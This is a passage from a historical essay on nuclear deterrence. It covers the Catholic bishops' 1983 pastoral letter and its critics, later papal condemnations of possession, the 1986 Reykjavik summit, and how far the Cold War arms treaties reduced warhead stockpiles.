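The bishops applied these criteria to particular weapons and plans. They opposed weapons that were vulnerable to attack but could quickly destroy enemy silos, and noted that several experts put the MX and Pershing II in this class. They also opposed preparations to fight a nuclear war that went beyond deterrence, and anything that blurred the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Besides the halt, they asked for deep cuts by both superpowers, a comprehensive test ban and better safeguards against unauthorised use. They wanted all sides to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons and any that an invading army might overrun early in a war.

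Schelling could have accepted most of this list, because much of it would make a first strike less attractive. The third criterion goes beyond his doctrine, since it makes the acceptability of a stable deterrent depend on whether it is leading toward disarmament.

### A threat that nobody could morally carry out

Albert Wohlstetter attacked the bishops in the magazine Commentary in June 1983. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, he summarised his case against the Western habit of threatening to annihilate Soviet society when doing so would also destroy the West. He argued that a government guided by slogans such as "Deterrence Only" and "Use, Never" would have no response it was willing to carry out if deterrence failed, even after a small nuclear attack that left it with every reason to want to survive. He wanted weapons accurate enough to destroy military targets with far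 fewer civilian deaths, so that a government could carry out its threats.

This was a fair criticism of "Use, Never", but the bishops had stopped short of that position. Their defenders could also say that deterrence works through uncertainty, since no Soviet leader could count on an American president to obey the bishops after a nuclear attack. The bishops had relied on similar reasoning when they wrote that the risk of escalation by accident or miscalculation would help deter a conventional attack on NATO. But this reply uncomfortably implies that deterrence works partly because the enemy expects Americans to do what the bishops forbade.

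The greater accuracy Wohlstetter proposed makes it easier to hit military targets without killing civilians, but the bishops warned that a purely counterforce strategy might make war more likely in a crisis. Such a strategy also would not have saved the people living near 60 targets in Moscow. But the bishops, who rejected attacks on cities and objected to weapons that threatened silos, never explained what a permissible deterrent should be aimed at.

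Novak objected to the disarmament condition. He argued that if Krol was right that possession was tolerable only during serious efforts to disarm, the moral standing of the American deterrent would depend on whether other nuclear powers were willing to negotiate. The third criterion partly avoids this problem because it applies to a government's own choices. The United States could decline to build a destabilising missile whatever position the Soviet Union took at the Geneva talks.

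Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans, a former paratroop chaplain, rejected the bishops' whole approach. He said that if the Allies had followed the bishops' reasoning, they would never have attacked German cities and the Nazis would have won. The rule against attacking civilians would have forbidden those attacks, and the bishops had written of the wartime bombing with horror. But Hannan did not prove that the Nazis would have won without it.

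### Conditions without a judge

The bishops acknowledged that "many strong voices" among them challenged deterrence, arguing that it had not led to substantial disarmament. These critics also feared that some people would use even a conditional acceptance to reinforce the arms build-up, which is the legitimation objection in religious terms. The bishops respected the objection but did not change their conclusion. Archbishop Raymond Hunthausen of Seattle had already withheld half his income tax in protest at military spending and called the Trident submarine based near his city "the Auschwitz of Puget Sound".

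The text plainly has the weakness that pacifists saw. The bishops set no deadline for progress on disarmament, no measure of that progress and no procedure for withdrawing their acceptance, so a government could ignore every condition and still cite the word "acceptance".

In their 1986 pastoral letter *In Defense of Creation*, the bishops of the United Methodist Church, one of America's largest Protestant denominations, rejected any use of nuclear weapons. Unlike the Catholic bishops, they also concluded that the churches should no longer bless deterrence, even as a temporary justification for keeping the weapons. But they did not ask the United States to disarm alone. They wanted the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals together in agreed stages, so in practice they too expected the weapons to remain for a while. The two churches disagreed mainly about whether to call keeping them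 in the meantime acceptable.

The Catholic bishops argued that an outright condemnation would have required technical judgments about hypothetical events, such as how far a small nuclear exchange would spread. That defence is weak, since they had made such a judgment when they condemned first use. A better one is that condemning possession would have obliged them to tell Catholics in missile crews what to do, and to say what should protect western Europe in the meantime. The Methodists had no full answer to these questions either.

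### From acceptance to condemnation

The American bishops reviewed their judgment in June 1988. Many people had expected them to repudiate deterrence completely, according to Bullert's hostile account in *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense*, but they did not. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles was six months old, so the bishops could reasonably think disarmament had begun. In autumn 1989 Hollenbach, who had defended the letter, said it seemed "already dated", according to Crisis Magazine's *Ten Years After*. In *The Harvest of Justice Is Sown in Peace* (National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1993), the bishops wrote that eliminating nuclear weapons should be a "policy goal" as well as a moral ideal, but they did not withdraw their acceptance of deterrence.

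The Vatican moved further toward abolition. In his message for the 2006 World Day of Peace, quoted in First Things' *Keeping the Peace*, Benedict XVI called reliance on nuclear arms for security "not only baneful but also completely fallacious". In December 2014 the Holy See presented a paper, *Nuclear Disarmament: Time for Abolition*, at an intergovernmental conference in Vienna. The paper recalled that the Church had accepted possession provisionally, on the condition that it was a step toward disarmament, and concluded that the nuclear powers had not met this condition.

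That conclusion was open to dispute, because the number of nuclear warheads in the world had fallen from more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s to about 16,000 by 2014. But the nuclear powers were modernising the weapons they kept and had no agreed plan to eliminate them. The Holy See therefore had the better case on the bishops' third criterion, which concerns the direction of policy rather than the size of the arsenal.

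In November 2017, weeks after the Holy See had ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons, Pope Francis told a Vatican conference that the threat to use such weapons, and "their very possession", deserved firm condemnation. At Hiroshima in November 2019 he called both their use and their possession immoral. In 2017 he stressed the humanitarian effects, the risk of accidental detonation and the climate of fear that the weapons create. He did not rely mainly on Grisez's argument about intention. He did not say in either speech what Catholics who serve in nuclear forces should do, or how quickly a state should disarm if its rivals refuse.

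The case gives Falk some support. The Church attached no penalty to its conditions, and for three decades no government lost its acceptance by modernising its arsenal. But the conditions also gave the Vatican a standard for judging the nuclear powers, so it could condemn the possession of nuclear weapons in 2017 without disowning what John Paul II had written. By then, however, the Cold War had been over for a quarter of a century, and condemning deterrence no longer meant opposing Western policy at the height of a confrontation with Moscow.

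Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, has kept to Francis's position. In August 2025, on the 80th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, he urged people to reject the illusion of security through mutual assured destruction. In May 2026 he called nuclear disarmament "a service to peace and the dignity of the human family", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026). Two months later he wrote that true peace comes through disarmament rather than nuclear deterrence, as The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges nuclear disarmament in new book* reported. On 25 November he appealed again for an end to the arms race, according to ICN's *Pope appeals for an end to wars and the arms race*.

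CNS's *Encyclical* reported that Leo also asked, in his first encyclical, whether the just-war framework remains valid for modern warfare. The American bishops had used that framework in their 1983 letter both to condemn attacks on cities and to leave open the possibility of a limited nuclear response.

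## The 1986 Reykjavik summit and the resistance to abolition

On 11 and 12 October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and talked about eliminating all their nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks broke down over missile defence. Some of Reagan's allies were more alarmed that the two men had come so close to agreement than that the talks had failed.

### Two leaders who wanted abolition

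Reagan disliked relying on the threat of retaliation. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the second morning at Reykjavik records his complaint that the ABM Treaty left people with no other protection. He expected SDI, his planned missile shield, to make it possible to give up nuclear missiles, and then to protect everyone if a future Hitler rebuilt them. He compared the shield to the gas masks that people kept after governments outlawed poison gas.

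Gorbachev wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons without a missile shield. On 14 January 1986 he sent Reagan a plan to do so by 2000. The Nuclear Museum describes a first stage, of three, that would last five to eight years and include halving intercontinental missiles and ending tests of space weapons. Nuclear tests would stop in the second stage. Many American officials dismissed the plan as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). George Shultz, his secretary of state, recalled in his memoirs that Reagan asked why they should wait until the end of the century.

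The officials had reason for suspicion, since Khrushchev had made a similar offer in 1959 without expecting the West to accept it. But on 4 October Gorbachev repeatedly told the group preparing for Reykjavik, in private too, that his ultimate goal was the total elimination of nuclear weapons, according to Soviet notes that Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) published in *The Reykjavik File*. The Americans did not expect this. Shultz's briefing book assumed that the best available result was a ceiling between 5,500 and 6,400 ballistic missile warheads, and a White House expert predicted that Reagan would have to "smoke" Gorbachev out.

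### The bargaining

Gorbachev opened with a package of proposals, recorded in the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). Each side would halve its strategic forces (long-range missiles and bombers), and the Soviet Union would substantially cut the heavy missiles that most worried Washington. Both would remove their medium-range missiles from Europe, and Moscow would no longer count the British and French forces against the American total. In return, both would promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and to test space weapons only in laboratories. Gorbachev also accepted on-site inspection.

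Reagan found this encouraging, but he also wanted to cut the medium-range missiles in Soviet Asia, because they were mobile and could return to Europe. He offered to share SDI with Moscow and invite Soviet observers to the tests. That afternoon, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev handed him a sheet of figures and proposed cutting every category by half, so negotiators could stop arguing about sublimits. Reagan thought the Soviets would still have more weapons than the Americans, but he called the idea interesting.

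Two teams of experts worked through the night and settled on limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side. On Sunday morning Gorbachev conceded a limit of 100 Soviet medium-range warheads in Asia, and the United States could keep 100 on its own territory. He then asked when the Americans would start making concessions.

By the last session, both sides had accepted a ten-year commitment to the ABM Treaty and a 50 per cent cut in strategic forces in the first five years. For the second five years, the Americans proposed eliminating all offensive ballistic missiles, while the Soviets wanted to eliminate bombers too. The Soviets thought the American version would leave the United States with an advantage in bombers and cruise missiles.

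Gorbachev asked why the American text covered all strategic weapons in the first period and only ballistic missiles in the second. Reagan answered that he had thought the Soviets were mainly interested in ballistic missiles. After some confusion, he asked whether Gorbachev meant to include cruise missiles, battlefield weapons and everything else, and said he would be fine with eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do it. "Let's do it," Shultz replied, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session. Reagan suggested that their negotiators in Geneva draft a treaty, and Gorbachev agreed.

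The Soviet record, in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), gives almost the same exchange, so there is little doubt that it took place. The exchange was very short, and nobody mentioned inspection, conventional armies or the other nuclear powers. That morning Reagan had said that if the superpowers stood together and told the others to disarm, it was hard to think of a country that would refuse, and Gorbachev had agreed.

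### One word

The ABM Treaty prohibited the development and testing of space-based defences, but since 1985 Reagan's administration had argued that the ban did not apply to new technologies such as lasers. Reagan could therefore promise to observe the treaty strictly and still test SDI in space. Gorbachev wanted the text to confine such tests to laboratories.

Deep cuts made the American missile shield matter more to Moscow. A shield that could stop 500 warheads would let 4,500 through if the enemy had 5,000, but none if the enemy had only 500. Reagan answered that there would be no missiles left to stop when the United States deployed its shield. That was a good answer if both sides completed the cuts, but Gorbachev also had to consider what would happen if they stopped halfway, when Soviet forces were much smaller and the Americans had already tested a shield.

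Reagan asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev said he could have understood a request to buy more grain from American farmers, but this was a matter of principle. The meeting ended at 6.50 p.m. Reagan wrote "The price was high but I wouldn't sell" in his diary, which Klein quotes in an article for History.com.

Both men probably overestimated what was at stake. Soviet scientists had already told Gorbachev that extra warheads and decoys could defeat a shield cheaply, and the United States never built the one Reagan imagined. On 30 October the Politburo discussed allowing tests on the ground and in the air, though not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton describe this as largely accepting Reagan's position, which overstates it a little, because Reagan had refused to rule out tests in space. The change might still have been enough to keep the talks going, but when the Soviet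 foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, raised the subject in November, Shultz would not discuss it.

### What they had agreed

Gorbachev had insisted that his proposals were a single package, so the failure to agree on testing prevented agreement on the rest. The American offer was also conditional. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State*, the additional US commitments depended on an agreed schedule for eliminating all ballistic missiles by 1996. The leaders therefore reached no formal agreement, although they had come close on several points.

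| Subject | Position at the end of the talks |
|---|---|
| Strategic forces, first five years | Both sides accepted a 50 per cent cut |
| Medium-range missiles | Both accepted none in Europe and 100 warheads each elsewhere |
| Leaving the ABM Treaty | Both were willing to rule it out for ten years |
| Strategic forces, second five years | The Americans wanted to eliminate ballistic missiles, the Soviets bombers as well |
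| All nuclear weapons | Both leaders agreed aloud to eliminate them within ten years, but had no text |
| Testing of missile defences | No agreement |
| Missile defences after ten years | The Americans wanted freedom to deploy, the Soviets further negotiations |
| Nuclear tests | Both accepted talks but disagreed about their purpose |

The Reagan administration soon retreated from abolition. In his *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), Reagan said he had offered to eliminate all ballistic missiles. A directive he signed on 3 November left out what he and Shultz had said about eliminating all nuclear weapons. He also endorsed a paper by his national security adviser, John Poindexter, arguing that the United States could not commit to eliminating them in ten years, according to HuffPost's *Did Reagan Favor Abolishing Nuclear Weapons?* In December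 he told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the Soviets had brought up the idea, but both countries' records of the final session show that he raised it himself.

Reagan seems to have given Margaret Thatcher a more accurate account. In the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *No.10 record of conversation (MT-Reagan phone call on Reykjavik summit)* (2015), he describes an offer to eliminate all American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The foundation cannot reconcile this with the American record of the same call.

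### The reaction of allies and strategists

The news was a "deep and nasty shock" to Thatcher's office, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Selections from MT's files as Prime Minister, 1986-88*. She arranged to see Reagan at Camp David on 15 November. Even the plan to eliminate only ballistic missiles alarmed her, and she wrote "Security of West in danger" in her *MT notes (Camp David meeting with President Reagan)* (2017). She went mainly to get Reagan to link the elimination of nuclear weapons to cuts in Soviet-bloc conventional forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thatcher Visits U.S.; Concerned by Arms Moves*.

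Britain also had its own interest at stake, because the United States could hardly go on supplying Trident after scrapping its own ballistic missiles. Reagan assured Thatcher that the sale would go ahead, as Connell reported in *Thatcher wins Reagan pledge to sell Trident* (1986). At her *Press Conference after Camp David talks*, Thatcher read out a statement that gave priority to a treaty on medium-range missiles, a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons and a ban on chemical weapons. It also confirmed that NATO still needed nuclear deterrence, and it did not mention eliminating ballistic missiles. The Times nevertheless concluded in *Thatcher talks fail to bridge chasm* (1986) that Europe's step-by-step view of disarmament was as far as ever from Washington's "grand vision".

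The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, visited Washington in October and also asked for nuclear cuts to be linked to conventional forces. The French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, complained that the superpowers could settle Europe's security without the Europeans.

James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, made the fullest case against the summit in Foreign Affairs that winter. He argued that Western security had depended on nuclear deterrence for four decades, and that Reagan had nearly given up that deterrence without consulting the allies or the military and without a plan for dealing with Soviet conventional strength. He thought it fortunate that the dispute over SDI had prevented an agreement the United States would later have had to repudiate. On the left, The Nation's *October 11, 1986* blamed Reagan for sacrificing the only substantial nuclear cuts in history to SDI.

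Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the ABM Treaty, published a joint article in April 1987. They were mainly worried about the proposed treaty on medium-range missiles, which they wanted to tie to a better balance of conventional forces, but they also warned Western leaders against entertaining Soviet talk of a world without nuclear weapons. Nixon wrote in a 1988 book that Reykjavik had threatened Western interests more than any summit since the 1945 Yalta conference on postwar Europe.

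### The Joint Chiefs' bill

Reagan's November directive told the Joint Chiefs to plan for the elimination of ballistic missiles by 1996, with no more risk and no more money than existing plans allowed. They replied that they could meet either condition but not both. In a summary that Carlucci forwarded in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Carlucci)*, they estimated that keeping the risk constant would cost an extra $390 billion or so. This included $139 billion for nuclear forces, mainly other strategic weapons to replace the missiles, $110 billion for defences against bombers, submarines and hidden missiles, and about $140 billion for conventional forces. They recommended postponing the goal and pursuing the 50 per cent cut as a "more immediate alternative".

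The Chiefs had already told Reagan in December 1986 that a 50 per cent cut would not endanger deterrence. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*, the army's chief, General John Wickham, warned that without ballistic missiles the army would need to be able to fight in Europe for twelve weeks instead of six, and that each week cost about $14 billion. Reagan assured them that he was not "living in a dream world".

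Shultz challenged their conclusion in February 1987. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, he calculated that $390 billion came to about $30 billion a year in constant dollars, roughly a tenth of the defence budget. He thought voters might pay that to escape "this terrible threat", and said that whether Congress would provide the money was a political judgment, not a military one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered that it was sound military advice to try a 50 per cent cut first and see what happened.

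Shultz was right about the money and Crowe was right about the order, but neither was discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons. The Chiefs had estimated the cost of a world in which both superpowers kept nuclear bombers and cruise missiles, and more than a third of that cost was for nuclear forces that abolition would have made unnecessary. Abolition might have required larger armies instead, but the Chiefs did not estimate their cost.

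Their advice partly supports Falk's objection, since they openly offered a limited cut as an alternative to a more radical goal. But Moscow had already rejected the American plan. In their October 1986 *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, Nitze and Timbie reminded Shultz that the Soviets had never agreed to eliminate ballistic missiles alone.

Nitze, who had led the American experts at Reykjavik, and Timbie suggested a small strategic force instead. Each missile would carry one warhead and could have several silos, and both sides would give up shorter-range nuclear weapons and the deployment of missile defences. The extra silos would protect the missiles by making them harder to find. In the earlier example, an attack by 100 warheads, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying its silo, left about 20 of 100 missiles. The same attack would leave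 about 73 if the missiles were hidden among 300 silos. Nitze and Timbie thought future leaders could then keep this force or go on to zero.

### How good the objections were

The conventional imbalance was a strong reason not to abolish all nuclear weapons by 1996. The Warsaw Pact had much larger conventional forces in Europe, which NATO offset by threatening to use nuclear weapons first. Reagan had told Gorbachev that they would need to deal with conventional weapons too, but neither had a plan. The objection was weaker against eliminating only ballistic missiles, because NATO would have kept other nuclear weapons. The Chiefs themselves called the effect on the conventional balance uncertain. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, noted that if Moscow spent more on bombers, it would have less for its army. The imbalance was also not permanent, since a 1990 treaty required deep cuts in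 conventional forces in Europe.

Even if the armies had been equal, the American guarantee to Europe would have remained a separate problem. The United States had promised to use nuclear weapons, if necessary, to defend its allies. General Paul Kelley of the Marine Corps told Reagan that this promise had "really depended on ballistic missiles". Yet it had always required a president to risk American cities for European ones. Weinberger argued that without Soviet missiles, and with better air defences, the United States could limit the damage to itself. That would make it somewhat more likely to use nuclear weapons first, which would help deter a conventional attack. On his reasoning, eliminating ballistic missiles might have strengthened the guarantee. But the allies were right that abolishing all nuclear weapons would have ended it.

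The evidence best supports the complaint about preparation. In the final hours, Reagan was unsure which weapons the Soviets wanted to eliminate, and his advisers had revised the American text during an hour's break. But this was an argument against signing an agreement in Reykjavik, not against abolition. The leaders meant to leave the drafting to their negotiators, who would have had to address the questions the leaders had left open. Careful preparation had also led American officials to expect only a modest compromise on warhead numbers, while Gorbachev, who had prepared too, arrived with a much bolder offer.

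Some critics thought no amount of preparation would help. The Los Angeles Times' *Thatcher to Reagan* argued that neither superpower would believe the other had really given up its ballistic missiles, so even negotiating their elimination would increase instability. Such distrust was plausible, and Weinberger admitted that the Chiefs had not fully assessed the risk of breakout. But the prediction about negotiations was wrong, at least in this case, since relations improved after Reykjavik and the two governments signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles the following year.

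### Whether deep cuts needed two abolitionists

Krepon (2021) claims that deep reductions "became possible only with the pairing of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev", because both were abolitionists who cared little for orthodox thinking about deterrence. The records from 1986 partly support this. Reagan's officials had expected to bargain over a few hundred warheads, and Gorbachev's colleagues were uneasy about any apparent concession. Gorbachev later overruled his General Staff, which wanted to keep some of the missiles that the 1987 treaty eliminated.

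Ford argues the reverse, that the waning of the Cold War made arms reductions possible. This argument fits the early 1990s better than 1986, when Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan and Washington expelled a group of Soviet diplomats within days of the summit. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles came almost two years before the Berlin Wall fell.

Soviet weakness is a better explanation for Gorbachev's urgency. According to notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev warned on 4 October, at the same meeting where he called for abolition, that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. This private warning supports the view that the American build-up influenced him, although War on the Rocks notes that his biographer William Taubman plays down the build-up's influence. But weakness does not always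 make a government want fewer nuclear weapons. Russia was much weaker in 1993, when it dropped the Soviet promise not to use them first.

Ordinary negotiation also mattered. Reagan and Gorbachev had endorsed a 50 per cent cut in principle at Geneva in 1985, and the Joint Chiefs could accept one without wanting abolition. Krepon himself says that George H. W. Bush, who was no abolitionist, accomplished more in arms control than any other president, helped by the Soviet collapse, so the word "only" is too strong. Economic pressure gave Gorbachev a reason to seek cuts, while the two leaders' dislike of nuclear weapons helps explain why they considered such large cuts so early.

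Reagan's abolitionism also hindered arms control at Reykjavik. He would not trade SDI because he thought a world without nuclear weapons would need it. A president who saw the programme as a bargaining chip might have left with an agreement to halve strategic forces. Instead, a treaty reducing those forces was not signed until 1991, and its cuts were smaller.

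## Whether Cold War treaties led toward disarmament or entrenched deterrence

The Cold War series of nuclear treaties began with a partial test ban in 1963 and ended in 1991 with START I, which finally reduced strategic forces. Diplomats who worked on these treaties often describe them as successive steps down, in which the superpowers first capped their arsenals, then scrapped one class of missile and then cut the rest. The number of warheads in the world more than doubled between 1963 and 1986, and has since fallen by more than four-fifths. But neither the rise nor the fall followed the treaties closely, so historians still disagree about what the treaties achieved.

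### The Partial Test Ban

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted a complete ban, but could not agree on how many inspections a year were needed to tell secret underground explosions from earthquakes. Washington asked for seven and Moscow offered two or three. The treaty therefore left underground tests legal, and did not limit their number or the weapons themselves.

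The two superpowers had carried out about 550 nuclear tests by the time they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, and they carried out nearly 1,200 more before American testing stopped in 1992. The average rose from about 30 a year to about 41, although they never again matched the roughly 175 tests of 1962. The treaty did end most of the fallout. China, which had not signed, carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980, according to the weapons analyst Hans Kristensen.

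Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, told the Senate that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty could increase America's nuclear lead, because American scientists were better at testing underground. The historian James Cameron recounts this in *What History Can Teach* (2020), and argues that the treaty mainly helped settle the superpowers' dispute over Germany. Moscow feared a West German bomb, which would be much harder to develop without atmospheric tests. In return for the ban, Moscow would leave West Berlin alone. McNamara privately told the West German chancellor that their two countries should "continue to expand their forces".

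Falk's objection depends on there being an agreement that weakened a movement that was otherwise making progress. The Partial Test Ban is the best candidate, since protest dwindled on both sides of the Atlantic after it. But the largest American groups had campaigned mainly against testing, not for abolition, and from 1965 the Vietnam War drew many of their members away. The treaty more clearly kept them from winning a complete test ban, because few voters worried about the tests it still allowed deep under the Nevada desert. Governments did not conclude a complete ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

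### SALT and the multiple-warhead problem

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in 1972, the ABM Treaty on missile defences and the Interim Agreement. The Interim Agreement froze each side's missile launchers (silos and submarine missile tubes) for five years at roughly the number it had built or was building. The United States could keep 1,054 silos and up to 710 tubes, and the Soviet Union about 1,600 silos and up to 950 tubes. The agreement did not limit bombers, missile accuracy or the number of warheads per missile.

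The last omission mattered most. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs).

Suppose again that two states each have 100 missiles in silos, and that a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it attacks. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker has 300. It can aim two at every silo, using 200 warheads from 67 missiles, which leaves each silo a 4 per cent chance of surviving.

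| After a first strike | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 67 |
| Silos destroyed | 80 | 96 |
| Missiles the attacker keeps | 0 | 33, with 99 warheads |
| Missiles the victim keeps | 20 | 4, with 12 warheads |

If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker uses 67 of its own missiles to destroy 96 of the victim's, and still has enough left to threaten the victim's cities if the victim retaliates.

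Both states have exactly 100 launchers in either case, so the change would not affect their compliance with a treaty that limits launchers. Nitze and Timbie later suggested building extra silos. If the victim had 300 silos for its 100 missiles, the attacker would use all 300 warheads, one on each silo, and about 20 missiles would survive. But a limit on launchers would rule this out, because even an empty silo counts as a launcher, and the Interim Agreement prohibited new ones. Schelling himself recognised that the cap made the problem worse, as Cameron notes in *Negotiating Primacy* (2025).

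MIRVs threatened a state much less if it kept its missiles at sea. In 1980, by American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States had 24 per cent on land and half on submarines. MIRVs therefore threatened the Soviet Union more than the United States, although American officials complained mainly about the danger to their own silos.

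Warhead numbers grew quickly under the cap. By 1975 the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles, adding 1,100 warheads without a single extra silo. Moscow deployed its first land-based missile with MIRVs in 1974. A list by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reproduced in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, gives these totals for nuclear warheads of every kind:

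| Year | United States | Soviet Union | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 27,912 | 14,478 | 42,810 |
| 1980 | 24,304 | 30,062 | 55,246 |

The American total fell because the United States was scrapping old short-range weapons while it added strategic ones. Soviet strategic warheads alone rose from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s, according to *Overselling and Underperforming* (2021) by David Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon official from 2017 to 2019.

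A ban on MIRVs might have prevented this. Some American negotiators wanted to limit them, but officials who wanted to keep the American lead prevailed. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the policy, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of MIRVs would be like. Still, the Soviet Union had been building silos rapidly before 1972, and without the freeze it might have built more silos as well as putting more warheads in each.

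SALT II, signed in 1979, was meant to correct the omission. It limited each side to 2,400 strategic missiles and bombers, falling to 2,250, and allowed at most 820 land-based missiles with MIRVs. It also barred both sides from adding warheads to existing types of missile, which mattered because the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could have carried far more than its ten warheads. But the limits were high enough that the Soviet Union could have deployed its 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each and 512 missiles with six, a total of 6,152 warheads, or almost six for every American silo. The Senate never voted on the treaty, though both governments mostly observed it until 1986.

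Cameron reports that by 1985 Schelling thought arms control had "gone off the tracks". Schelling still approved of the 1972 agreements, but complained that negotiators had since argued over numbers of weapons and neglected accuracy, speed and the ratio of warheads to targets, the factors that made a first strike tempting.

### The INF Treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the SS-20s, the Pershing IIs and the cruise missiles at Greenham Common. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

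The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, or British and French forces. It also did not cover warheads, which each side could remove before destroying a missile and then reuse. The world had more than 68,000 warheads in 1987, so the treaty's direct military effect was small.

It was still a different kind of agreement from SALT. Both governments gave up modern weapons they had only recently deployed, and Moscow gave up more than twice as many as Washington. Moscow also let American inspectors into its missile bases, after three decades of calling such inspections espionage. Freeze supporters had predicted that a total ban would be easier to verify, and verification did become easier once negotiators agreed to ban the missiles worldwide instead of leaving each side the 100 warheads discussed at Reykjavik.

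The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile.

### START I

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed on 31 July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 strategic missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. No more than 4,900 of the warheads could be on ballistic missiles, and no more than 1,540 on heavy missiles. The Soviet Union therefore had to scrap half of its 308 SS-18 heavy missiles.

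The real ceiling was well above 6,000 because of the way the treaty counted bombers. A B-52 could carry 20 long-range cruise missiles but counted as only 10 warheads, so 150 B-52s could carry 3,000 missiles while using 1,500 of the American allowance. A bomber with no long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it held. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, Soviet analysts calculated that the United States could deploy 8,336 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380.

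The treaty's main limits did not cover cruise missiles on ships and submarines. Each side promised not to deploy more than 880 nuclear ones, but there were no inspections. The treaty did not restrict missile defences or accuracy, and both sides could replace old weapons with new ones as long as they stayed below the ceilings. The Congressional Budget Office, in a report that Trachtenberg quotes, concluded that the cuts would only return the two arsenals to their size in 1982, when the negotiations began.

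### What brought the stockpiles down

The next table gives estimates of all intact warheads, including retired warheads not yet dismantled. The figures up to 2009 come from the list that CNDP reproduced, and those for 2013 come from *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013). The latest figures, updated to the beginning of 2026, come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

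| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 24,401 | 45,000 | 70,481 |
| 1991 | 17,287 | 35,000 | 53,562 |
| 1995 | 12,144 | 27,000 | 40,344 |
| 2000 | 10,577 | 21,000 | 32,632 |
| 2009 | 9,400 | 13,000 | 23,100 |
| 2013 | 7,700 | 8,500 | over 17,000 |
| 2026 | 5,042 | 5,420 | 12,187 |

Of the 12,187 warheads in 2026, about 2,440 were retired, nearly all of them American or Russian, and the other 9,745 were available for use. HumanProgress' *Nuclear arsenals dwindle* gives a lower total for 1986, 64,449, which seems to leave out retired weapons, since its American figure matches the official count of usable warheads. If so, the number of usable warheads has fallen by about 85 per cent since 1986.

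Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) puts the increase at roughly 130. The world total, which includes retired warheads, is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling weapons they retired earlier, though more slowly each year.

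Nobody can say exactly how much of the fall in warhead numbers came from treaties, unilateral decisions or the Soviet collapse. These treaties did not require the destruction of warheads, and they did not cover short-range weapons or those in storage, as Kristensen and Norris point out. The Soviet figures are also rough. In the full list, they fall by exactly 2,000 every year from 1986 to 1996, which suggests an assumed rate of dismantling rather than a count.

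The American figures are much better because the government has declassified the size of its usable stockpile for each year. The next table shows when the stockpile shrank from 23,317 warheads in 1986 to 3,748 in 2023, using NNSA's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021) and the U.S. Department of Energy's 2024 update under the same title.

| Period | Fall in usable American warheads | Share of the whole fall | Main events |
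|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1991 | 4,309 | 22% | INF Treaty, retirement of older weapons |
| 1991–1993 | 7,497 | 38% | Bush's unilateral withdrawals, Soviet collapse |
| 1993–2003 | 1,484 | 8% | START I took effect and both sides carried it out |
| 2003–2007 | 4,318 | 22% | George W. Bush's decision to cut the stockpile by nearly half |
| 2007–2023 | 1,961 | 10% | Further retirements, New START |

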